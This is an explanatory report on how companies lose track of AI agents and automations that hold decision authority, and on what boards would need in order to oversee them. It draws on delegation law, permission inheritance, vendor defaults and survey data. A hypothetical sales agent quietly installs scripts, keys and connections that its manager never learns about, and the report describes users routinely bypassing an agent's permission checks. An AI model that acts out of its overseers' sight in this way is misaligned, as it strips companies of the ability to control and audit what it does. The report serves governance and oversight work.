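# Why companies lose track of their AI agents and automations, and what boards would need to oversee them

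## What it means for software to hold authority in a company

Software inside companies now approves invoices, issues refunds, changes customer records and closes accounts, all of which used to require an employee's decision. Decision authority is the practical power to bind the company or change its records, money, systems or dealings with people. Companies have established ways to give employees this authority and record it, but they often skip those steps with software. Unrecorded authority is decision authority held by software that is not on any list a responsible person maintains.

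### The terms

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly decides on actions and tools carry them out. For example, an agent might read a complaint, look up the order, issue a refund and check that the refund went through. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) counts software as an agent if it uses a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools, such as a command line or a browser, that act on its surroundings. Size and price don't matter, so a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines both qualify.

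*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, instead emphasizes autonomy, meaning that agents decide and act with limited human supervision. The test by parts is easier to use for making a list of agents, because anyone with access to the software can check whether it has a loop and tools. The amount of supervision may change from week to week without anyone changing the code.

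An automation is a script, workflow or bot that follows fixed rules, such as a nightly script that closes customer accounts after two years without a purchase. A workflow that uses an AI model to label an email and then follows a fixed branch is still an automation, because its rules, not the model, determine what happens next. An embedded AI service is an AI feature inside software that the company bought for another purpose. For example, a recruitment system bought to store applications might begin to rank them after an update.

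Software gets access to other systems through a machine identity, which is a credential such as a service account, key or token. For example, a web shop may use a key to write orders into the warehouse system. A machine identity that still works but no longer has an owner or a known purpose is called an orphaned account.

The owner is the named person who answers for what an agent or automation does. For instance, the head of customer service has to explain a wrong refund even though an engineer maintains the program. Vendors use the word differently. In Microsoft's identity system for agents, an "owner" is an optional technical administrator. Every new agent identity must also have a "sponsor", the business representative accountable for the agent's purpose, who is closer to what this report calls an owner.

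An inventory is a maintained list of a company's AI systems, agents and automations, such as a spreadsheet that the IT department rechecks every quarter. Its completeness is the share of running agents and automations that it lists. Shadow AI is AI used at work without the organisation's approval, such as when a salesperson connects a personal AI account to the customer database. Shadow AI and unrecorded authority only partly overlap. An unapproved chatbot used to polish emails makes no decisions for the company, while an approved product may contain a feature that makes many decisions but is missing from the inventory.

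### How a company delegates to a person

A board acts collectively and would be too slow if it took every decision itself. Boards therefore delegate specific powers to committees, individual directors or other people, as the British law firm Greenwoods explains in *Can a director delegate their powers and responsibilities*. In the UK, *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008* supplies standard wording for this. Under this wording, the directors choose the person or committee, the means, the extent, the matters or territories, and the conditions. They may allow the recipient to delegate further, and they may revoke the delegation in whole or in part.

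The paperwork for delegating power is equally ordinary. ORIC's *Delegating board powers*, guidance from the Australian regulator of Indigenous corporations, tells directors to minute a resolution that names the power, the person who receives it and the dates on which the delegation starts and ends. It recommends a register that everyone in the corporation can consult, and suggests that directors ask delegates to report on how they use their powers. Limits are often set out in a schedule that lets staff at one level commit the company up to one sum and their managers up to a larger one. ORIC also says that the board "can delegate their power and authority but never liability."

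Software, by contrast, receives access when someone creates a service account, pastes a key into a settings page or clicks "allow". That step gives the software power, and an administrator can usually withdraw it later by disabling the credential. The other steps of a formal delegation tend to be skipped. No resolution or schedule names the power, the holder is identified only by an account name, and nobody has asked for a report on how the power is used. Any end date applies to the credential rather than the task.

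Limits on authority often don't carry over to software, even when they seem to. Access rights define which systems a program can reach and which operations it can perform there, but seldom for what purpose or up to what amount. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a guide for directors from the Australian law firm MinterEllison, gives the example of an agent that is authorised to book travel but may also need technical access that lets it approve expenses or reassign budgets unless someone spells out the constraints. Employees' access is frequently too wide as well, but an employee has read the policy, knows that the expenses screen is for somebody else, and can lose their job for using it. Software's access will exceed its authority until someone builds the limit in.

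One could argue that a manager who uses an agent is still the person deciding, with a better tool, just as a company does not delegate to a calculator or a rubber stamp. That is mostly right for a script with fixed rules, at least while somebody remembers the rules, but it fits less well where the manager could not have predicted the outcome and did not look at it. The Model Articles refer to delegating to a "person or committee", and an agent is neither, so on a plain reading the power remains with the manager. Buying a software licence does not settle whether the manager was free to let something else exercise that power.

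Evans and colleagues want companies to write role descriptions and authority matrices for agents, as they do for staff. The technical work needed to match this is unfinished. Booth and colleagues list as open questions how to handle an agent acting "on behalf of" someone, and how to limit an agent's access to what a task requires when nobody can fully predict those requirements. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still soliciting comments in November 2026. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the draft used "AI".

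### One invoice, four pieces of software

A hypothetical company receives an invoice for £8,400. An AI feature in its accounting package reads the invoice, and a six-year-old script matches it to a purchase order. An agent running under the purchasing manager's login approves it. At six in the evening, a scheduled job pays everything that has been approved.

| Step | Who decided? | Under whose authority? | Where is that written down? |
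|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (embedded AI service) | The vendor's model picked out the supplier, amount, bank details and cost code | The finance team's, through a feature that arrived with an update | In the licence for the package, which does not mention the feature |
| Matching (script) | An analyst, once, by allowing a 2% difference between order and invoice | Unclear: the analyst has left, and the script's service account still works | In the code |
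| Approval (agent) | The agent, after reading the order and the supplier's emails | The purchasing manager's, up to £10,000 | The ledger and the signing schedule name the manager; neither mentions the agent |
| Payment (scheduled job) | Nobody that day; the treasurer, when setting up the job | The treasurer's, under the company's mandate with its bank | In the mandate and the job's settings |

The approval is the most worrying row, even though it has the best paperwork. An auditor who pulls the file finds a named manager who approved within a written limit. The manager holds the formal authority, meaning the right to decide, but the agent held the real authority, meaning actual control over what was decided, and the record doesn't show this. KPMG, which sells advice on the subject, asks in *Agentic AI* how a company keeps its financial controls auditable when AI executes transactions.

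When an agent uses a manager's login, investigators have no separate account to find. Giving the agent its own account would help, but only partly. The activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft's business services, record requests from an agent's user account as requests from a user. Investigators have to combine these logs with the sign-in logs to find out what kind of user made the requests.

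Suppose further that the invoice carries a new bank account number. The reading feature copies it correctly. The script compares amounts and ignores bank details. The agent finds a matched invoice and an email explaining the change, so it approves the invoice, and the job pays it. If the email was fraudulent, the company has lost £8,400, even though every component did what somebody set it up to do. Nobody decided to accept the new account number, because no step was responsible for that decision. A clerk handling the whole invoice might have telephoned the supplier.

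### How many do we run?

Suppose the same company has three business units, each with its own copy of the approval agent's settings and its own manager's login. At the end of the month, each unit's agent starts ten copies of itself to clear the queue. The reading feature, the script and the payment job each have one machine identity and serve all three units. A director who asks how many of these things the company runs can get five different correct answers.

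| What one counts | Answer | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Products bought | 2 (the accounting package and the agent product) | The script and the payment job, which nobody bought |
| Configured agents and automations | 6 (three agents, the reading feature, the script, the job) | How much each of them does |
| Running copies | 33 at the month-end peak, perhaps none at night | Anything idle at the moment of counting |
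| Machine identities | 3 | All three agents, which use the managers' logins |
| Kinds of delegated decision | 4 (what the invoice says, whether it matches, whether to approve, when to pay) | How many programs share a decision |

Real products produce the same spread. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a company deploys one "Sales Assistant Agent" five times, for two regions and three types of customer. The five deployments share one template, but each has its own agent identity. Each identity may also have a user-type account for systems that require one, for up to ten accounts in total. All five deployments appear under the same name in the administrator's console.

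In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask whether a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection is one agent or eighteen. The answer depends on whether one counts models, running instances, or groups that pursue a common goal. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into stable units with goals of their own. They think the law will need both, because people cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. A company listing its agents does not have to settle the question of thick identity, because it needs to know on whose authority the thirty copies approve invoices, and that is the same whether they are one agent or thirty.

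The unit matters most when someone divides one count by another. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports a figure from CrowdStrike, a security vendor that sells a discovery tool: 18,000 agents found at a company that had approved 300. The article does not define what counts as one agent. If the 300 are approved configurations and the 18,000 are installations on individual laptops, both numbers could be right, but their ratio would not measure how complete the company's records are.

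Delegated decisions are probably the most useful unit for a board, since they correspond to the lines of a signing schedule. They are also the hardest to count. A scanner can find programs and credentials, but someone who understands the business has to work out which decisions the company has delegated to those programs.

### Three things a company may not know

Companies that say they have lost track of their software may mean any of three problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

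A company may not know that a system exists. In the invoice example, the reading feature came with an update, and nobody in finance thinks of it as AI. Scanning machines, checking vendors' release notes and asking staff can help the company find such systems.

A company may know that a system exists without knowing what it is able to do. For example, everyone in purchasing may know that the approval agent uses a manager's login, but nobody has checked whether that login can also change a supplier's bank details. If it can, so can the agent. Finding out requires tracing permissions, and even a full trace shows only the limits of what the agent can do. As *AI Identity* (2026) points out, the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so checking an agent's credential confirms which agent it is but doesn't predict what it will do next.

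A company may also not know who is accountable for a system. Its inventory could describe the matching script's permissions in full but still list an analyst who has left as the person responsible. Software can require people to fill in that field, but the entry may not identify anyone who has agreed to be accountable. Microsoft says each agent identity should have a designated party accountable for its actions and access. Its system allows up to a hundred sponsors per agent, including whole groups, and when a user creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor, that user generally becomes the sponsor automatically. The board remains legally responsible for what it delegates, but there may be nobody below it who can explain the system and has the authority to switch it off.

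A company can assign accountability for its agents and automations before it has found them all. It can decide today that the head of purchasing answers for every program that approves a purchase, including those nobody has found yet. It still makes sense to organise the work in stages, starting with discovery. Andrew Obadiaru, the security chief at the testing firm Cobalt, advises roughly that order in Columbus's article: find the agents, then map them to their effective permissions.

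### Before AI, and what agents add

Software held authority in companies before language models existed. Staff have used spreadsheets to set prices or calculate bonuses since spreadsheets first appeared. Later came office bots that click through screens as a clerk would, often using a clerk's password. Researchers call technology that employees use without the IT department's approval "shadow IT". Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies that found chief information officers vastly underestimate its extent. They also cite a study that followed 27 such systems after they were discovered; the companies phased them out, replaced them, or kept them under the management of IT or the business unit. The matching script in the example contains no AI, and it is arguably the worst documented of the four.

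Agents change the cost of making such things and the range of what they do. The analyst who wrote the matching script had to know how to program, whereas a purchasing manager can now describe the task to an agent and get a working tool. Agents also act with their user's privileges, and they leave scripts and connections behind them, some of which call a model and act in turn. Canale and Soulis put this into a small model. Each month a company retires a share δ of its unapproved tools. A share φ of those tools is agentic, and each agentic tool creates σ new ones. Agent users, A in number, create ρ each. The stock X then follows

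X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X + ρA

and grows exponentially once σφ exceeds δ. With 5% of tools retired each month and one tool in ten agentic, the threshold lies at one new tool per agentic tool every two months. Below it the stock levels off, though at a higher level than before agents. The model is an argument and measures nothing: Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, and they concede that staff attention and computing budgets would slow the growth in any real company. The cheapness of new tools and the use of the user's own privileges have better support, and those two are enough to turn an old housekeeping problem into a faster one.

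## How authority passes to software without a decision to delegate it

Companies typically rely on three controls that could stop software from gaining authority unnoticed. Purchasing staff look at a product when someone wants to buy it, a security team reviews a system before it goes live, and in access reviews every few months, managers confirm who still needs access to what. But software can gain authority without a purchase or a launch, and it can do so between access reviews. When it does appear in a review, it may be listed under an employee's name.

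Vendors' manuals are good evidence of what their products allow and which settings are on by default, but not of how often customers have problems. Theories from economics and public administration explain how authority can move without anyone deciding to move it. These theories are mostly about people, so applying them to AI agents is an argument by analogy.

No single source of AI agents seems to dominate. Techzine's *Everyone works with AI agents, but who controls the agents?* reports on a survey of 1,050 IT decision-makers by Deloitte and Salesforce, which sells AI agents. The split was almost even between ready-made agents (36%), agents embedded in platforms (34%) and AI that companies built themselves (30%). The article presents these figures as shares of organisations, but they add up to 100%, so they may be shares of agents instead.

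### Agents that staff build for themselves

Low-code tools let people build software by describing what they want or by joining ready-made blocks. Google added one, Workspace Studio, to its office suite in December 2025. *Now available* (Google, 2025) explains that an employee types a request, such as a reminder every Friday to update a tracker, and Google's AI model builds the agent. Each organisation's general preference for new Google products determined whether the tool started on or off. *Is Google Workspace Studio’s Rollout Already Ahead of Your Governance Policy?* (Law, 2026) points out that employees need no sign-off from the IT department.

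Purchasing staff never see such an agent, because the company already pays for the suite. The security team may have reviewed the suite, but nobody asks it to review an agent that sends a Friday reminder. An administrator can disable the tool for the whole company or for one group, so somebody had a choice. But leaving it on only allows staff to build agents, without defining what those agents may do.

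Agents may also gain new abilities later. At launch, an agent built in Studio could draft an email but not send it. In August 2026, Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced that agents could now take such actions themselves. Google also added safeguards. Each agent gets only the privileges it needs and an identifier that appears in the logs, and administrators can suspend agents from a dashboard. These safeguards covered only newly created agents, with support for existing ones to follow. If a company's staff had been experimenting since the spring, the new controls would not at first have covered its oldest agents.

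An agent usually needs access to other systems, and the quickest way to provide it is the builder's own login. This is an example of permission inheritance, in which an agent uses the access rights of the person who created or runs it. Suppose Anna, who works in payroll, can open everyone's salary record, but Ben, a team leader, cannot. Anna builds an agent to answer questions about holiday allowances, connects it to the payroll system with her own login, and shares it with Ben. When Ben asks the agent what his colleagues earn, it sends the query under Anna's login. The payroll system checks Anna's rights and returns the salaries, and the agent shows them to Ben.

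An access review would find nothing wrong. Of the two, only Anna needs access to payroll, and only she has it. The payroll system's log shows a query from Anna. The only trace of the problem is Ben's permission to use an agent that supposedly deals with holidays.

A governance specialist in healthcare described the same problem with patient data in an interview for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026). Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and this was one of ten interviews, so it shows what specialists worry about rather than how often the problem occurs. Microsoft confirms the mechanism in its documentation for Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. It warns that users of an agent that runs on its maker's credentials might see data or take actions reserved for the maker. Copilot Studio still allows such agents by default. Microsoft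 recommends the maker's credentials for low-risk tasks, such as looking up a support telephone number, and the user's own credentials where access to data must be restricted, but the maker has to recognise which case applies. In July 2026, Microsoft was still developing a feature to block the sharing of agents that rely on their maker's credentials, according to its roadmap (Microsoft, 2026).

Administrators can already forbid agents from using their makers' credentials, but a user must then be signed in whenever an agent uses a tool. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background would stop working, so a company that wants agents to work overnight can't simply ban makers' credentials, despite the risk.

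An agent also inherits permissions when it runs with the rights of its current user. Ben then gets no access to new data, but the agent can do anything his account can do, just as the approval agent can with the purchasing manager's login.

### Scripts that outlast their purpose or their owner

Developers have long left scripts running after they were needed. Suppose a developer has to correct thousands of badly formatted customer addresses. She writes a script, gives it a key to the customer database and schedules it to run every night, planning to turn it off when the errors stop. They stop after a month, but the script keeps running.

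Purchasing didn't review the script because the company hadn't bought anything. Security reviews usually cover products that a team releases, and nobody released this script. Lists of installed software miss it too, because a script of a few dozen lines has no installer, as Canale and Soulis point out. The key may well appear in an access review, but a manager who doesn't recognise it has a reason to approve it anyway, since removing it might break something.

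Companies are probably building more of their own software. Canale and Soulis cite press coverage of a 2026 McKinsey survey in which almost one respondent in three worked for an organisation that had skipped a software purchase because AI coding agents could build the product in-house. An organisation that skips a purchase also skips any review the purchase would have triggered. The AI developer Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Neither figure measures how many scripts have been left running.

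When an employee leaves, the IT department normally disables their account. Whether their automations keep running depends on whose credentials they use. In Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for building workflows, a workflow without a valid owner can fail if it relies on the leaver's account, according to Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization*. Adding a co-owner in advance may not prevent this because each step still runs under the connection that someone originally authorised, as Collab365's *Shared Power Automate flows can still die* explains.

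The company at least finds out about these failures, because somebody will notice that a report has stopped arriving. But a script with its own service account keeps working after its author leaves, so nobody has a reason to look for it. The automations that a company discovers when people leave are therefore likely to be the ones that lost their access, while those that still have it are harder to find and matter more.

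Fixing the failures can add to the hidden group. The obvious way to keep a useful workflow running is to move it to a service account, which stays active when employees leave. That makes the workflow more reliable, but the next departure won't bring it to anyone's attention.

Microsoft offers administrators a script that finds orphaned workflows, meaning those with no owner or co-owner still listed in the company's directory. The script doesn't flag a workflow whose only remaining co-owner received editing rights years ago and has never opened it. Only people with special privileges can see the ownerless workflows, so a department can't easily check for its own.

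### Features that the vendor switches on

A company can usually use new AI features in software it already licenses without placing a new order, and its security team approved the software before those features existed. In December 2025, for example, Microsoft added a setting that allowed its Copilot assistant to use Anthropic's models. The change took effect on 7 January 2026. According to Microsoft, the setting was on by default for most commercial customers but off in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association countries.

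European customers got a different default a few months later. Microsoft told them, in a notice reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, that a separate setting would make Anthropic's models available in those Office applications from May 2026 unless they changed it. In July, Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) announced models operated by OpenAI. These were off at first but due to switch on automatically 15 days later unless administrators opted out.

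These changes affected which company's models process a customer's documents. They show how defaults work, but not that authority changed hands, because they didn't by themselves allow software to approve or pay anything. Defaults can have larger effects, as with the recruitment system that begins to rank applicants after an update.

Microsoft did notify its customers and let them refuse, but such a notice may not reach the person who should decide. An IT administrator can find the setting but may not know whether the head of recruitment wants software to rank applicants, and may have two weeks to find out. MSSP Alert's opinion piece *Approved software is creating a new shadow AI blind spot* suggests that few companies have anyone who reads the release notes for every application. It gives no figures, but this is plausible for a company with hundreds of applications.

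The law firm Marks & Clerk advises companies to turn off AI features where the software allows it, to require internal approval before turning them on, and to seek contract terms that oblige vendors to give advance notice. Companies that do this still have to recheck their settings because, as TechTarget points out, a later update could turn a feature back on.

### Advice that becomes a decision

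Software that only makes recommendations seems to have no authority, since a person still has to approve them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, examined the same arrangement between people. In their model, a superior has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate investigates the options. The superior learns what the options are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A superior who is informed chooses the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal, because she might pick something worse on her own. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The probability that the subordinate in effect decides is therefore

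(1 − E) · e

This term also appears in the superior's expected payoff:

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

Here B is the profit from the superior's favourite project, α is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is her cost of becoming informed. In this model, approving the proposal is the superior's best choice when she lacks the time to investigate, so doing so is not careless.

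Aghion and Tirole wrote about human subordinates, so this application to software is only an illustration. A reviewer can check 20 cases a day and approves the rest unread. The software finds a workable answer in 95% of cases (e = 0.95).

| Cases per day | Share the reviewer checks (E) | Share the software decides, (1 − E)e | Cases the software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 19 |
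| 100 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 76 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.855 | 171 |

The reviewer does the same amount of checking in every row, and the written rules don't change. Somebody decided to send more cases through the system, and as a result software settles 171 of them without anyone having decided that it should. More than half of the shift to software has happened by the time the volume reaches 40, when the reviewer may feel no more than busy.

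At 200 cases a day, there are also nine that neither the reviewer nor the software can answer well. Aghion and Tirole assume that a subordinate who doesn't know the answer says so and recommends doing nothing. A language model may recommend something anyway, in which case the software decides all 180 unchecked cases.

The reviewer has more options than the illustration shows. She could check the 20 largest cases instead of a random 20, which would leave the software with most of the decisions but perhaps not most of the money. She could also refuse to approve anything she hasn't read. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's basic model has no reason to refuse, because an informed subordinate's proposal never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. If an unread invoice could be fraudulent, holding it may be wiser, but the backlog would then grow by 180 cases a day.

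In the original model, E and e depend on how much effort each person chooses to make. The superior investigates until the burden of a little more effort equals its benefit, (1 − αe)B. She therefore checks less when the subordinate is better informed or shares more of her goals. If α is 0.8, an increase in e from 0.5 to 0.95 reduces that benefit from 0.6B to 0.24B. Applied to software, the model implies that a better product gives the reviewer less reason to check, even if the number of cases stays the same.

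*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) reaches a related result, also theoretical, in a model that includes an AI from the start. If a company needs a person to keep learning about the choices, it may do better to leave the decision with that person, and even to invest less in the AI's reliability. Stanford GSB (2020), the business school where Athey works, compares the risk that the person stops learning to falling asleep at the wheel.

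Aghion and Tirole find that a firm can benefit from overloading its managers, because subordinates who expect less interference put more effort into finding good projects. This probably doesn't carry over to software, which doesn't search harder when its reviewer is busy, so the company loses control without gaining that benefit. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that principal-agent theory, the branch of economics to which Aghion and Tirole's model belongs, assumes agents who pursue their own interests under a contract and fits AI only imperfectly.

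Checking every case might not be enough to keep control either. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI that supports managers' decisions. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final approval. For example, a manager may carefully compare three suppliers but never consider a fourth that the software left out.

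Real authority is difficult to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and correcting for proposals that subordinates withhold because they expect a refusal. The closest figures for AI agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks for permission before it takes certain actions. Users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

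A rejection rate of 3% could mean that most of the requests were harmless, but users have also turned many of the checks off. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience.

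The company measured real behaviour, but only on one product, used mostly for programming, and it was explaining why it had changed the default. We can't infer from this how a finance clerk treats an agent's payment proposals. The gap between 3% and 39% does suggest that people will object when they get a whole plan to judge, and that a long series of small requests is a poor way to keep them in charge. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that it is still an open question how many agents one person can reliably oversee without getting tired.

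### Discretion moves to the people who design the system

When a reviewer stops deciding, some of the power to decide passes to whoever determined how the software handles a case. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this shift at Dutch public agencies, including the one that awarded student grants. Officials there once had great freedom in judging applications. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education.

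The agency installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, initially to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so the computer gradually took over more of the assessment. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. A new law confirmed the change in 1986. After that, the computer decided alone, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

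The formal decision to change the system came about twenty years after the first computers arrived, and by then most of the authority had moved. The people who approved the earlier steps would not have seen any of them as delegating power.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion remained but had passed to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turned the law into working software. They had to define vague terms and decide how different processes would connect. An administrative court rejected one of these choices, the interpretation of the travel expense rules built into the student finance system. A mistake in the software affects everyone to whom the rule applies, rather than only the cases handled by one official.

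Students also benefited, because the software's decisions could not be influenced by whether they arrived by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research at comparable agencies that found a strong improvement in the legal quality of decisions supported by expert systems. Their objection concerns accountability. The old safeguards applied to officials who handled individual cases, and nobody had built equivalent ones for the software's designers.

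They limit their argument to large agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed legal rules, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Instructions to weigh several interests are harder to program than "if this, then that" rules. Language models weaken that limit, since a manager can now tell an agent in ordinary words to approve "reasonable" refunds. The agent will then interpret "reasonable" in every case, and the manager may not know how.

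*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents in companies. It argues that an agent doesn't seek power for itself but still affects who holds it, because the people who design and configure the agent gain actual control beyond their formal authority, often without scrutiny from others in the company. The argument is theoretical, and the paper offers no data to support it. These people may also be harder to identify in a company than they were in the Dutch agency, because an agent's configuration may combine a vendor's defaults, a purchasing manager's instructions and a script that another agent wrote.

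### Agents that create more tools

A sales manager asks an agent to combine two reports every Monday. The agent writes a script, installs a software package the script needs, saves an access key and schedules the job. It may also set up a connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents use outside tools and data. The manager sees the combined report but never learns what the agent installed. Nothing triggers the usual controls, because nobody bought or released anything and the key carries the manager's own access rights.

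Canale and Soulis examine how quickly such tools could multiply with their own model of unapproved tools. They start without agents. Suppose A employees each acquire κ unapproved tools a month, and the company retires a share δ of the existing stock S each month. The stock in month t + 1 is

S(t+1) = (1 − δ) · S(t) + κ · A(t)

The number of unapproved tools stops growing when tools are retired as fast as new ones are acquired, so δS = κA and S = κA/δ. Without agents, this number is limited by how many people acquire the tools.

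With agents, each user creates ρ tools a month, far more than κ. The agentic share φ of the stock, now called X, also adds σ new tools a month per agentic tool, or σφX in total. This gives the full equation:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

The number of tools grows exponentially when σφ, the number of new tools created per existing tool each month, exceeds δ, the share of tools retired each month. Suppose one tool in five is agentic and each of those creates a new tool every two months, so that σφ is 0.10. If the company retires 5% of its tools a month (δ = 0.05), the total grows by 5% a month and doubles in about 14 months, even if employees add no tools themselves.

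If the company triples its retirement rate to 15% a month, the multiplier falls to 0.95 and the number of unapproved tools eventually levels off at ρA/(δ − σφ). When every employee uses agents and creates one tool every two months (ρ = 0.5), this comes to 0.5/0.05, or 10 unapproved tools per employee. A company with 1,000 employees would have 10,000, ten times as many as in Canale and Soulis's example without agents. To return to that lower level, the company would also have to slow the creation of tools, for example by offering approved alternatives or restricting which MCP connections agents may install.

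Canale and Soulis chose these values to show how the model behaves and didn't fit them to data. They don't claim that any company is above the threshold. Much of the evidence that rapid growth is plausible comes from analysts' forecasts and vendors' surveys, and the forecasts mostly cover software that companies have approved. The model is also linear, so growth above the threshold continues forever in the model.

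The most serious gap is still the lack of any known measurement of σ. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools in which tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of usage between late 2024 and early 2026. This shows that agents are acting more often, but not that the things they create go on to create others.

The model's retirement rate includes both tools that the company removes and tools that their users abandon. An abandoned script may still have a working key, like the address script that kept running after the errors had stopped. The number of tools in use could therefore level off while the number of working credentials without an owner kept rising.

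## What managers and staff report

Most published figures on how far companies have lost track of their software come from surveys and interviews. These are cheap to run and can cover thousands of companies, but they reflect only what respondents know and are willing to say. Many of the sponsors sell tools for finding or controlling AI agents. Universities, regulators and statistical offices have less to gain from worrying results, but they have mostly asked about AI in general.

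### Staff who don't mention their AI tools

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The University of Melbourne ran the study independently but shared the cost with KPMG. Among employees, 58% said they regularly and deliberately used AI at work, and most used free public tools rather than those their employer provided. Almost half admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy and uploading sensitive information, such as sales or customer data, to public tools. Over half avoided revealing when they had used AI and presented its output as their own.

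The answer about policy is hard to interpret because only two in five employees said there was a policy on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Some of the others may have been thinking of older rules, such as a ban on sharing customer data, and some may just have meant that their employer would object.

Concealment is the bigger problem for a company compiling an inventory. Asking staff what they use is one of the cheapest ways to find unapproved software, and it only works if they answer honestly. But these respondents were hiding AI's part in their own work, and using a chatbot to draft a report, for example, rarely gives software any authority. The fieldwork also ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Google only added its agent builder to its office suite almost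 a year later.

### What financial firms tell their regulators

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise UK financial firms. It drew responses from 118 firms. Of those that used AI or planned to, 46% said they had only a "partial understanding" of the technologies, and 34% said they had a complete one. The main reason for partial understanding was that many of the models came from outside suppliers. Firms also expected embedded or "hidden" models to be among the three fastest-growing risks over the next three years, which suggests that some suspected they had AI they couldn't see.

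These firms said 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The median firm reported nine uses, while the medians for large UK and international banks were 39 and 49. A large bank reporting 49 uses is presumably counting broad applications, such as fraud detection, rather than each script or agent.

The regulators' fourth survey, the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, with its detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents. They could report several kinds:

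| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

At most 9% had agents that execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to have them within a year.

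The 2024 figure of 2% for full autonomy was a share of AI uses, while the later 2% is a share of firms, or about two of the 105, so the two figures don't show that autonomy has stayed level. The low figure also describes formal rather than real authority, since a questionnaire about types of agent doesn't measure how often people approve an agent's proposals without reading them.

Participation was optional. While the survey was open in July, Berchem (2026) wrote in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that all firms were "encouraged" to complete it. Firms with good records may have found that easier, and any firm has a reason to look well run to its regulator, so the unflattering answers are more believable. Of the 105 firms, 94% had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their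 systems. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. In 2024, firms said they understood suppliers' models less well than their own.

Ownership was also unclear. In the 2024 survey, 84% of firms using AI had someone accountable for their AI framework as a whole, but most firms named three or more people or bodies as accountable for AI. This may be a sensible division of work, or each may assume that another is overseeing the AI.

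### How many businesses use AI at all

Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Bureau publishes nationally representative survey results every two weeks. The office provider WeWork analyzed the same survey and found that the share had reached 21.7% by July 2026. Its analysis appears in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

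Even this survey's results depend heavily on its wording. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", then switched to asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old question, the rate had risen by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in a year, which implies a level just under 10%. Under the new question, it was about 18% at the end of 2025. Much of the jump probably came from the new wording, since a bakery that used AI only to write advertisements could have answered no in the summer and yes in the winter without changing how it used AI.

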